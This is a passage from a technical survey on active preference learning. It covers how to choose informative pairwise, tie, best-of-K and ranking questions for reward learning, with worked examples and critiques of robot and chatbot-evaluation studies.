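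Like Canal and colleagues, they represent options and people as points in a space, where a person at w prefers nearer options. Under constant noise, moving the options further apart keeps making the answers more reliable. A common alternative divides the gap by the distance between the options, which makes that distance irrelevant. Nadagouda and colleagues instead assume that the person perceives each squared distance with an error proportional to the distance itself. Writing A for the squared distance from w to q and B for the squared distance from w to p, the probability of choosing p is the logistic function, or another symmetric noise curve, applied to

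(A − B) / ( σ₀ √(A² + B²) )

where σ₀ sets the overall noise. When p and q are both far from w in opposite directions, A and B are large and similar in relative terms, so the choice is close to a coin toss.

The earlier example of a person's preferred speed shows how the assumed noise affects selection. The learner estimates the speed at about 5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares constant noise with the confidence-aware model at σ₀ = 0.3, using the logistic curve for both.

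| Speeds offered | Constant noise (bits) | Confidence-aware (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

Under constant noise, the most extreme pair wins. Under the confidence-aware model, the moderate pair wins, which is the behaviour Nadagouda and colleagues wanted.

But the nearly identical pair scores ten times higher than it does under constant noise, which looks like a weakness of the model. The modelled answers depend only on the ratio of the two squared distances. If the person's ideal speed is exactly 5.1, then B is zero and they choose 5.1 over 4.9 about 97% of the time, and they would choose it just as reliably over 5.099. So the formula makes near-identical options ambiguous only when both are some way from what the person wants. It also implies that the learner can keep getting about 0.6 bits from each answer by moving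 the options closer together as its belief narrows. Halving the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.05 metres per second would take roughly two questions, compared with about 75 under constant noise with speeds 2 metres per second apart. Real people surely stop noticing differences at some point, and a fixed minimum error in each perceived distance would capture this.

The selection method, Info-Synth, designs the pair directly instead of searching a list. It assumes a Gaussian belief and centres the pair on the mean, which makes the predicted answer 50:50 and so maximises the predictive entropy. To minimise the expected answer noise, the only remaining term, it lines the pair up with the direction of greatest uncertainty and finds the best distance by a one-dimensional search. A rough formula puts each option at a distance of √Tr(Σ) from the mean, where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the belief, so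 the options move closer together as the learner becomes more certain.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method in three settings. On artificial data in four dimensions, Info-Synth located the simulated person more accurately than random pairs. It performed about the same as an earlier method for designing pairs at σ₀ = 0.001 and clearly better at σ₀ = 0.1. They concede that the earlier method was built for a different response model. The results of these experiments are averages over only five runs.

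The second setting used real labels from a dataset of Reddit post summaries. The learner followed one annotator with 1,874 comparisons and then two others with 1,010 and 837. It could only use pairs the annotator had already judged, so it designed an ideal pair, discarded the judged pairs least like the ideal one, and scored the rest by information gain. This matched the accuracy of scoring every pair and took much less time. Both methods used the new response model, so the result doesn't show whether that model describes the annotators better than Bradley–Terry does.

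In the third setting, the learner tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, and Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment. A program simulated the human engineer. Its choices were nearly random when two trajectories had similar errors and became more reliable as the difference grew. Very dissimilar trajectories did not make it less reliable, so it did not behave as the confidence-aware model assumes. None of the three settings tested whether people answer less reliably when options are very different.

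### When the person doesn't look closely

Xing is concerned with a different source of pair-dependent noise, limited attention. An answer from a chatbot may be fluent but wrong in a way that takes effort to notice. The difference in reward is then large, but a hurried judge's choices may still be close to 50:50. Economists model such behaviour as rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of a better choice against the cost of processing information. Under the standard form of that theory, the log-odds of a choice are the reward gap divided by the cost of information, plus a default tendency. Xing adopts a simplified version in which every query z has its own β:

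log-odds of the first option = η_z + β_z Δ_z

Here β_z reflects how much attention the person pays, and η_z covers habits such as preferring the longer answer or the one shown first.

When β_z is zero, the answer contains no information about the reward. If there is no default tendency either, the answers split 50:50 and their entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a genuine tie. A strong default tendency can even produce a clear majority that says nothing about the reward. When β_z is small, Xing shows that the information about the gap is approximately

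½ p(1 − p) β_z² Var(Δ) nats

where p is the probability that the default tendency alone would produce. Information is therefore proportional to the square of attention. A person who pays half as much attention provides a quarter as much information per answer.

At β = 1, Q2 is the best of the five queries. But suppose the difference between its two movements is easy to miss, so β falls to 1/6 for this query alone. The person then answers Q2 exactly as they would answer Q3 with full attention, with a 62:38 split, and the answer provides 0.044 bits. Q5 is now the best query, at 0.130 bits. A learner that assumes β = 1 for every query would still ask Q2 and would overestimate the information it gets by a factor of sixteen.

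Xing also derives a lower bound on the number of answers needed to find out which option is better. For a known gap size of 3 and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is one answer at β = 1 and 14 at β = 1/6.

Estimating the noise is harder when each pair has its own β than when one β applies to every question, because the learner can't measure the person's consistency on one pair and use the result on others. The answers to a single pair determine only the sum η + βΔ. Xing concludes that better query selection can't substitute for attention if it leaves attention unchanged.

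If one β applies to every pair and there is no default tendency, log-odds add up along a chain, so the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Different values of β for different pairs generally break this rule. Xing tested the rule on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The best fit with one score per model left 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% on average and would produce an excess this large less than 1% of the time.

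The violation is real but small. The best single score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for sampling noise. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the evidence. The votes for each pair of models also come from many people and many prompts, and Xing notes that this mixing could produce the same pattern without any differences in attention. The test therefore only weakly supports the attention explanation, and it can't identify which questions people didn't look at closely.

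A second case study used an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known on every trial. The steepness of the choice curve, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. This sixfold range is as wide as the one that reversed the order of Q3 and Q5 in the first table, so using a single β for all users could easily select the wrong question for some of them. Each extra second looking at an option was associated with an increase of 0.91 in its log-odds of being chosen, nearly as much as one step of actual quality, though people may also look longer at an option they have begun to favour.

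Response times in the same data may help detect near-ties. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and the average fell from 2.2 seconds on exact ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Xing suggests that annotation platforms could record response times to separate true ties from differences that people missed. However, the experiment varied the gap but not attention, so it doesn't show how long people take when they fail to notice a large difference. If they take as long as they do on ties, response time will not distinguish the two cases.

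## Whether informative questions are easy for people to answer

Bıyık and colleagues (2019) argue that choosing questions by information gain makes them easy to answer, in addition to making learning efficient. The score subtracts the expected noise in the person's answer. That noise is small when each kind of person would be nearly certain of their choice, so the score needs no extra term for ease.

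Their example is the choice between plate speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the person can't tell apart. With the same loss of reward per metre per second as before, Bradley–Terry predicts that the person picks the worse speed about 45% of the time, compared with about 7% when the choice is between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a self-driving car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

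### How far a high score guarantees ease

For two options, the claim follows from a simple bound. Let e be the chance that a person picks the option worth less to them. The entropy of a coin with probability e is at least 2e bits when e is at most one half, so the average error rate is at most half the expected answer noise. The noise is in turn at most 1 − EIG, because the predictive entropy cannot exceed 1 bit. Therefore

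average error rate ≤ (1 − EIG) / 2

If the choice model is right, a very informative question must be easy to answer. For example, Q2 has an information gain of 0.725 bits, so people must answer it wrongly less than 14% of the time. The actual error rate is 5%.

Easy questions are not always informative. Q4 is as easy as Q2 but provides no information, so a learner using information gain would choose Q5 instead, even though a speed-lover answers it wrong 38% of the time. Ease determines the learner's choice only when the questions' answers are equally hard for it to predict.

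The bound also averages over every person the learner considers possible. Q2 is easy for someone who cares only about speed or only about clearance, but someone who cares equally about both is indifferent. If the learner gives equal probability to every direction of the weight vector between those two extremes, the gain from Q2 drops to 0.35 bits. The average error rate rises to 20%, with rates for different people ranging from 5% at the extremes to 50% in the middle.

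Questions also get harder as the learner improves. Suppose the learner's belief about the gap is Gaussian with mean zero, so it predicts that either answer to each question below is equally likely.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance that the person picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 0.016 | 44% |

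Information gain should produce easy questions at the start of a session and harder ones towards the end. The learner can delay the harder questions by showing options that differ more, but only as far as the available movements allow.

### Wrong answers from simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the claim on 100 simulated users, each with randomly drawn reward weights, in four tasks. The tasks were an abstract linear system, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. The learner picked each question from a fixed pool of random pairs, either by information gain or by volume removal. The table gives the average number of wrong answers per user when the user had to choose one of the two options.

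| Task | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Reaching | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Information gain reduced wrong answers by a third to a half, with the largest reduction in the early questions, as the table of gaps would suggest. The text doesn't include the number of questions each user answered, so the error counts can be used to compare the criteria but not to calculate an error rate per question. Letting users answer "about equal" further reduced wrong answers under both criteria.

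The learner also recovered the true weights faster with information gain in all four tasks, measured by the average cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and samples from the posterior. The result was the same when three of the tasks were repeated with an optimiser designing the movements instead of picking them from a fixed list.

Bıyık and colleagues report that information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than picking pairs at random. Most of the difference in the table therefore comes from how hard the volume-removal questions were. This is unsurprising, because two identical options are an optimal question under the volume-removal criterion.

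The simulated users also made their choices with the same formula the learner used to predict them. The simulations show that the search finds questions that are easy according to the model, but only a study with people can show whether they find those questions easy too.

### Ratings from people

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a physical, single-armed Fetch robot. To encourage consistent answers, each participant first ranked the features, which were described in plain language. They then answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each criterion, in random order and without knowing which criterion had chosen each one.

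After every question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the choice had been easy, and said whether they could tell the options apart. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs in driving and tossing, but not with the robot. At the end of each of the two simulations, they significantly preferred a movement optimised for the reward learned through information gain to one optimised for the reward learned through volume removal.

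This is reasonable evidence that volume removal selects questions people dislike. It is weaker evidence about information gain, because volume removal was the only other criterion people tried. A group answering random questions would have shown whether information gain selects questions that are easier than random ones, and the simulations suggest the difference would be small.

The statistics also need some caution, because the test of the ease ratings treats the two sets as coming from unrelated groups, although the same people gave both. In the final comparison, as the paper describes it, participants rated how much they agreed that movement A suited them better than movement B. Movement A always came from information gain, so any general tendency to agree with statements would have favoured information gain.

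Another experiment in the 2020 article suggests that ease involves more than the gap in reward. Fifteen people trained the Fetch robot in two ways: by steering it through five demonstrations, and by giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They found steering difficult but did not rate the comparisons as significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question, and one found the questions hard to understand. The expected answer noise does not account for either problem.

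According to Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 article, an information-gain question may be easy to answer and still mislead people into thinking that the robot hasn't understood them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) examines this side effect in two in-person studies in which people taught a Fetch arm three tasks. One version of the robot asked questions purely for information gain, and the other also chose questions that would reveal what it had learned so far.

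Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) give a likely reason in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. A learner designed to estimate the whole reward function will often show two movements that it already rates as poor, because it needs their values too. To the person, the robot seems to be proposing two bad options.

### Confidence in the vibration study

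The game-controller study by Zhang and colleagues measured workload and confidence more directly. The vibration patterns varied in strength, in the balance between the controller's two motors, and in the rate and length of the pulses. People could replay each three-second pattern as often as they liked.

Participants rated their workload low, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. Effort scored highest at 7.7, with wide variation between people, and frustration averaged 1.6. Forty information-gain questions in a row seem tolerable, at least when each takes about 19 seconds. But nobody answered questions chosen by a different criterion, so the study can't show that information gain made the task easy.

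The confidence ratings also don't show whether people find informative questions easy to answer. The reported average of 4.38 out of 5 comes from the four comparisons each person made to test the finished model. In three of them, the model gave the two patterns clearly different rewards, and the fourth repeated one of these with the positions swapped. The model's 92.3% accuracy was measured on the same comparisons, so it too is based mostly on easy ones. Zhang and colleagues recorded confidence for all 40 training questions, but they don't report whether it fell as the model improved, as the table of gaps would lead us to expect.

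In a harder test, participants tuned their own favourite patterns by hand. On average, the model ranked these favourites above 81% of all possible patterns. In a space with four settings, the remaining 19% is a large region, about as big as a box covering two-thirds of the range of every setting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that after 40 comparisons the model has only low resolution, and that noise dominates people's choices between similar patterns.

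### Answer time and error

An ideal test would measure people's error rates and response times at different reward gaps. The tilted-bar experiment that Xing analysed comes closest. Its participants took longer over exact ties than over the largest gaps, so close comparisons take more time and yield less information. But the participants were judging angles, not stating preferences.

For robot movements or vibrations, that difference of 0.8 seconds probably matters little, because playing two three-second vibrations takes six seconds and playing two robot movements can take longer. The time a question takes may depend more on the length of its options than on how close they are.

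Error is harder to measure because researchers don't know a real person's reward, but they can give participants a reward to answer from. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) shows people three movements chosen under a known reward, then asks them to make ten comparisons in each task, which would let researchers count wrong answers. It also tests whether explanations that direct people's attention make the questions easier.

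### Putting a price on questions

Designers can also make ease an explicit target. Bıyık and colleagues suggest putting a weight on the expected answer noise, though they leave the idea for further research. Too large a weight can make the learner choose easy but useless queries. For the five plate-carrying queries, a weight of 2 makes the score the predictive entropy minus twice the noise. Q4 then scores −0.27 and Q5 scores −0.49, so the learner prefers Q4, which is useless. This happens at any weight above about 1.4.

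Their main proposal is the query cost from their stopping rule, under which the learner stops once every query has a negative balance:

balance = EIG(Q) − c(Q)

The cost can represent the person's time, the number of similar questions they have already answered, or how hard the question is to interpret.

The rule also limits how hard the questions get. If the threshold is 0.2 bits per question, the rule excludes any question that provides less, including those in the last two rows of the table of gaps.

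In the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost meant to favour questions about one feature at a time:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

The constant ε sets the overall level of the penalty. The formula subtracts feature differences from bits, although the two have no common scale. The penalty is ε for Q2, which differs by 3 on both features, and ε − 2.5 for Q5, which differs by 0.5 on speed and 3 on clearance. Q5 therefore has the higher balance by about 1.9, although Q2 provides more than five times as much information. A two-option question can provide at most 1 bit, so a large enough difference on only one feature will always outweigh the information.

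To set ε, they ran 100 simulated users and looked for the point where the learner's accuracy had stayed within a narrow band for three questions in a row. They averaged the ε values that would have made the best balance exactly zero at that point, then tested the average on 100 new simulated users. In all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where the accumulated balance peaked. A fixed cost per question worked similarly well.

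This procedure needs the true reward to measure accuracy, so it can't be repeated with a real person. The designer has to decide directly how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, or reuse the value from simulations.

### When the rule stops too early

Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal if and only if every query has a negative balance. For a list of k questions, the proof runs

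I(y₁, …, y_k; θ) − Σ c(Q_j) ≤ Σ [ I(y_j; θ) − c(Q_j) ] ≤ k × (best single balance) < 0

The first inequality uses the same property as the guarantee for greedy selection. The second inequality replaces every question in the list with the best one available now. If that question has a negative balance, so does any list of questions.

One half of the theorem holds: the rule never selects a question at an expected loss, because if some question has a positive balance, asking it and then stopping is better than stopping now. The other half covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. In the earlier example that started from a 73:27 belief, stopping lost an adaptive learner only about 0.009 bits, but the loss can be much larger.

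Suppose the learner is 90% sure that a person has typical tastes and spreads the other 10% evenly over 16 unusual ones. People always answer correctly, some comparison is available for every way of dividing the tastes into two groups, and each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The best single question is whether the person's tastes are typical. It provides 0.469 bits, so the information minus the penalty is −0.031 bits and the rule stops without asking it.

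But one time in ten, the answer would be that the person is unusual. That would leave 16 equally likely possibilities, which four more questions can settle. Each question provides one bit and carries a penalty of half a bit, so the four add 2 bits to the balance. The whole plan's expected balance is −0.031 + 0.1 × 2, or about +0.17. Dividing the 10% among more tastes raises this further without changing the value of the first question, so the loss from stopping has no upper limit. A fixed list does lose here, as the proof requires, since asking all five questions regardless of the answers provides 0.87 bits for a penalty of 2.5.

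In the 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, in another context, that greedy selection by information gain has no theoretical guarantee because information gain is not adaptive submodular, meaning that an answer can raise the expected value of a later question. They still keep the stopping theorem and its proof, which needs adaptive submodularity to cover a learner that adapts.

Stopping early most harms the people whose preferences the learner predicts least accurately. In the example, the robot settles on typical behaviour without asking, which suits nine people in ten but not the tenth. Looking two questions ahead would fix this case, because the first question plus one follow-up has an expected balance of +0.019. But with 500,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, an exhaustive two-step search would repeat the whole one-step search a million times before every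 question.

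## Tie answers, best-of-many choices and rankings

The derivation of expected information gain doesn't assume two answers, so the score is predictive entropy minus expected answer noise for any list of possible answers. With n possible answers, the gain is at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two answers, 1.58 for three and 3.32 for ten.

The number of possible answers need not match the number of options shown. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) shows the person a single candidate, such as a drug with a certain efficacy and certain side effects, and asks which of its L objectives most needs to improve. The paper models the person's utility as the smallest of the ratios f/w, where f is the candidate's score on an objective and w is the weight the person gives it. Only a gain on the objective with the smallest ratio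 raises this utility, so the answer reveals which objective that is. The method selects questions by BALD, and an answer can carry up to log₂ L bits. The printed likelihood multiplies L − 1 pairwise probabilities, so with three equally urgent objectives each answer gets 25% and the total is 75%. The probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1 before the entropy is computed.

### "About equal" as an answer

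Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 study of easy questions added a third answer, "about equal", to the two-option question. Their model has a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

This is equivalent to assuming that a person perceives the gap with random error and reports a tie whenever the perceived gap is between −δ and +δ. At δ = 0 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Bıyık and colleagues offer the tie answer only for pairs, because with three or more options the person would also have to say which ones seem equal.

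Q5, where the speed-lover's gap is +0.5 and the clearance-lover's is +3, shows what the extra answer does. At δ = 1 the probabilities are:

| Answer | Speed-lover | Clearance-lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38% | 88% | 63% |
| About equal | 44% | 10% | 27% |
| Second | 18% | 2% | 10% |

The predictive entropy is 1.263 bits and the expected answer noise is 1.050 bits, so the gain is 0.214 bits, compared with 0.130 when the person must pick one option. The speed-lover, whose preference is only slight, is over four times as likely to answer "about equal", so that answer moves the learner's belief from 50:50 to 81:19 in favor of the speed-lover.

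The tie option helps less when the two kinds of person have opposite preferences of equal strength, because a tie is then equally likely from either. The information rises from 0.725 to 0.772 bits for Q2 and from 0.044 to 0.050 bits for Q3. These gains come from the other two answers, because a person who can declare a tie on close comparisons makes fewer mistakes on the rest.

When the gap is near zero, the tie option adds information only if the threshold δ is below about 1.44. Above that, too many answers are ties. The Fisher information per question at this gap is 0.25 when the person must choose and 2a(1 − a)² with the tie option, where a = 1/(1 + exp(δ)). The tie option gives 19% more information at δ = 0.69, the best threshold, and 15% more at δ = 1.

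In the 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set δ = 1 for both the learner and the simulated users. In the table, the value before each arrow is the average number of wrong answers per user under forced choice (given earlier), and the value after it is the average with the tie option.

| Task | Information gain: wrong answers | Ties | Volume removal: wrong answers | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
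| Linear system | 2.8 → 1.1 | 6.3 | 6.0 → 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Driving | 3.5 → 1.7 | 9.0 | 5.3 → 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Tossing | 3.3 → 1.3 | 8.8 | 5.6 → 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Reaching | 3.5 → 1.6 | 9.1 | 5.1 → 2.1 | 11.3 |

Wrong answers fell by half to two-thirds, partly because answers that would have been wrong could now be ties. The learner also approached the true weights faster in all four tasks. To test whether the ties themselves were informative, Bıyık and colleagues ran a version that discarded them and never asked those questions again. Keeping the ties gave better results in driving, tossing and reaching, and made very little difference in the linear system.

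Volume removal still drew more ties than information gain. According to the paper, the tie option stops a pair of identical movements from being volume removal's best question. This is true at δ = 1, but by a small margin: the identical pair scores 0.642 out of a possible 0.667, and Q2 scores 0.586. For any δ up to 0.69, the identical pair is still the best question.

### An argument for discarding ties

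Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, seems to take the opposite view. Lee studies how many human votes it takes to show that one of two chatbots is better than the other. Lee drops every tie from the analysis, arguing that modelling ties can only lower the information per judgment.

Lee used Chatbot Arena data from pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs whose win rate was within 10 points of 50%. Lee recomputed the margin, the distance of the win rate from 50%, in three ways. For the pair at the tenth percentile, the margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with each tie counted as half a vote for each side, and 0.093 with ties counted against one model. Lee reports that detecting these margins takes 186, 300 and 385 votes. The paper's formula, 2.63 divided by the squared margin, gives about 150, 240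 and 300, which are lower but in the same proportions.

Those rising numbers overstate how many extra votes ties require. The formula assumes that every vote is a win or a loss, but counting ties as half-votes lowers the variance. If about 21% of votes are ties, the half-vote margin shrinks by 21%, which matches the fall from 0.133 to 0.105. Allowing for the lower variance, the evaluator needs about 190 votes, of which 150 are decisive. The only extra votes needed are the 40 or so that end in ties.

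Lee's disagreement with Bıyık and colleagues is largely about whether to count ties in the average. In Q2 with the tie option, a decisive answer gives 0.86 bits on average and a tie gives none, so Lee is right that including ties lowers the average, to 0.77. But a learner can't ask only the questions that will get a decisive answer, so it has to use 0.77 when choosing its next question. Lee's comparison also leaves out the alternative to offering a tie, a forced choice, which gives 0.725 bits.

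The aims also differ, because Lee wants to know the direction of one gap, and a tie gives no information about direction when it is equally likely whichever side is ahead. A learner estimating θ also benefits from knowing the size of a gap, because a small gap on one pair of movements constrains the weights that decide other pairs. Ties in Lee's data also carry information about size. The tie rate and the margin had a correlation of −0.575 across model pairs, so a high tie rate is evidence that two models are close.

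### Picking the best of K

The Boltzmann model already allows any number of options. With β = 1, its formula for K of them, known as the softmax, is:

P(i | θ) = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j)

The sampling formula from the two-option case then needs K terms per sample instead of two.

Suppose the plate-carrying robot considers three kinds of person equally likely: those who want speed, those who want clearance and those who want quiet. It can show a fast movement, a careful one and a quiet one, each worth 3 to the person who wants it and 0 to the others. Asked to pick the best of the three, each person picks their favourite 91% of the time, and the question provides 1.06 bits. Asking about only two of the movements provides at most 0.48 bits, because a third of people don't care about either. One three-way question therefore provides more information than two pairwise ones.

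Extra options can also reduce the information gain. For the two kinds of person in Q2, adding a movement that is as fast as the fast one and as careful as the careful one lowers the gain from 0.725 to 0.371 bits. Each kind of person now splits almost all their choices between their old favourite and the new movement, which gets 49% of the choices from both. Choosing the new movement therefore gives no information about which kind of person is answering. A designer who always fills a screen with options should check that doing so improves the score.

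The softmax gives too much total probability to groups of similar options. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* presents the standard case against its independence condition, discussed earlier, which economists call the red bus and blue bus problem. If a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus, painting half the buses blue should not make them more likely to go by bus, yet the softmax predicts that it will. Pitis gives a chatbot version in which, with ten paraphrases of one reply, one distinct reply and equal rewards, the paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability and the distinct reply about 9%. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), someone equally likely to prefer dogs or cats should still choose "dog" half the time when the list also includes "feline", but the softmax lowers the figure to a third.

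The fault is serious for robots because the space of possible movements is continuous and contains many near-identical ones. *LESS is More* (2020) calls this the duplicates problem and proposes a choice model that accounts for similarity between movements.

Under the softmax, n copies of an option act like a single option with ln n added to its reward. In Q5, showing the second movement twice raises the softmax score from 0.130 to 0.188 bits, and showing it six times raises it to 0.235, because the copies make the choice look closer. If the person sees the copies as one movement, this extra information doesn't exist. The learner also updates too much in that case. With six copies, if the person picks the first movement, it multiplies the odds that they are a clearance-lover by 3.6 instead of the correct 1.5.

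Duplicates do less damage when people have strong and opposite tastes. Duplicating one movement in Q2 changes the score only from 0.725 to 0.695, since few people are close enough to indifference for the extra copy to change their choice. *RLHF and IIA* relies on a similar effect in its alternative model, which divides the population into dog lovers and cat lovers, so adding "feline" leaves the share of dog choices unchanged.

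Pitis's remedy is the nested logit, which groups similar options and applies the softmax within each group. A second parameter μ governs the choice between groups, and n copies add (μ/β) ln n to their group's appeal. At μ = β this is the ordinary softmax, and the copies count for less as μ/β shrinks. The designer has to decide which options belong together, unless each question has only two options, in which case copies aren't a problem.

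### Rankings

A ranking can be treated as a series of best-of choices. The person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model:

P(a₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ … ≻ a_K | θ) = Π_i exp(R(a_i)) / Σ_{j ≥ i} exp(R(a_j))

K options can be ranked in K! ways, so a ranking gives at most log₂ K! bits, which is 2.58 for three options and 9.49 for six. How close a question comes to this maximum depends on how much people care about the lower places. The table compares the three tastes above with a second population, in which each person values the three movements at 6, 3 and 0 and all six orders are equally likely.

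| Population | Best pair | Best of three | Ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, indifferent between the rest | 0.48 bits | 1.06 bits | 1.12 bits |
| A full order of preference | 0.81 bits | 1.29 bits | 2.02 bits |

In the first population, the remaining items are equally likely to come second after the favourite, so a full ranking gives almost no more information than the top choice alone. In the second population, it gives more than 50% more. Under Plackett–Luce, a full ranking always gives at least as much information as a comparison of any two of its items, because the order of those two items within the ranking follows Bradley–Terry. Adding the popular item that halved the value of Q2 therefore could not have done so if people had ranked all the items.

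Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, used rankings because pairwise comparisons can fail altogether. Their learner gets answers from several people with different rewards, without knowing who gave which answer. Suppose half of them always rank A over B over C and the other half always rank them in reverse. Every pairwise question splits 50:50, as it would if everyone were guessing. Rankings distinguish this from guessing because B always comes second. Building on earlier theory, they show that rankings of K options are in general enough to recover a mixture of M rewards if M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!. Meeting this condition takes at least six options for two rewards and eight for three to six.

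Six options can be ranked in 720 ways, and an exact calculation would sum over all of them for every candidate question. Myers and colleagues instead draw 100 values of the unknowns from the posterior and simulate one ranking from each. For each ranking, they take the log of the ratio between its probability under the sample that produced it and its average probability under all 100 samples, then average these logs. They search for the best question by simulated annealing, swapping one movement at a time. Because the average for each ranking includes the sample that produced it, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The true gain could in principle be higher.

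They tested this on 1,000 trajectories from LunarLander, a simulated landing game, and on 351 recorded movements of a Fetch robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. In simulation, 75 pairs of experts with random rewards ranked six trajectories at a time. In LunarLander, information gain matched the final predictive accuracy of random questions with about 35% less data and that of volume removal, which did worse than random, with about 60% less. On the robot data, it needed about 25% less data than either. The error in the estimated weights did not differ significantly between the methods on the robot data, perhaps because the set of movements was small and most of them were extreme on some feature.

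Two online studies replaced the simulated experts with people. In LunarLander, 24 participants were told before each ranking either to land softly (60% of the time) or to stay in the air (40%), and the learner never saw the instruction. For the robot, 26 people answered in groups of two, each following their own preferences about the shelves. Each participant or group ranked 15 sets chosen by information gain, 15 random sets and 10 more for evaluation. Choosing sets by information gain led to significantly faster learning in both studies. It matched the final result of random sets with about 35% fewer rankings in LunarLander (9 or 10) and about 10% fewer on the robot.

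The method has to be given the number of rewards in the mixture. In a simulation with five true rewards, assuming five or seven worked best, and only the assumption of a single reward did significantly worse. The simulation's rankings had six options each, fewer than the condition above calls for, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary. The study did not compare rankings with pairwise or best-of-six questions, so it supports choosing rankings well but does not show that rankings are better than other questions.

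### Information per minute

Ranking six options takes longer than comparing two, so it is worth asking for only if it gives enough extra information. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) lets the learner choose among questions of the form "rank your top k of these l options" and pick the one with the largest expected gain per unit of cost. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract the cost, which requires deciding how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Dividing by the cost avoids that decision and suits a fixed budget.

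Zhao and colleagues timed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as they ranked hotels. Ranking l hotels took about 5.33 × l seconds, so a pair took 11 seconds and a ranking of three took 16. At those speeds, the rankings of three in the table above provide roughly 55% to 65% more information per second than the best pair. Naming the top k of ten hotels took about 32.25 + 1.38 × k seconds. Workers evidently spent most of that time reading the ten descriptions, since each further place in the ranking added little more than a second. The two fitted lines are rough, as they disagree by about nine seconds on a full ranking of ten. In simulations, questions chosen with three different information criteria led to about equally accurate predictions of preferences for a given budget, and all three criteria clearly beat random questions.

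In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) had people build a ranking by inserting one new item at a time. Users gave about 15 pairwise answers a minute but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering answers. Inserting an item into a list of three has four possible outcomes and so gives up to 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pair. Even at the slower pace, the maximum information per minute from ranking is therefore about the same as from pairs, and longer lists raise it further. Users rated ranking as high effort slightly more often, but they liked it best, and it produced better models of their utility. Zintgraf and colleagues chose items by expected improvement, a rule for finding the best option, so the result may not carry over to learning the whole reward.

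The format seems to matter less elsewhere. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) timed several answer formats on Mechanical Turk, and only Approval(3)-Rank took people significantly longer. Most participants found all the formats fairly easy.

These timings come mostly from items people can read or scan quickly. People have to watch a robot's movements, and six may take six times as long as one unless they play side by side, as in the interface Myers and colleagues used. Plackett–Luce also assumes that people are as careful about fifth place as about first. Anyone who rushes the bottom of the list gives less information than the score predicts, and the shortfall grows with K.

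## Choosing several comparisons at once

The criteria so far score one comparison at a time, and the learner waits for each answer before scoring the next. Many learners instead choose a batch of comparisons together, before any answer arrives.

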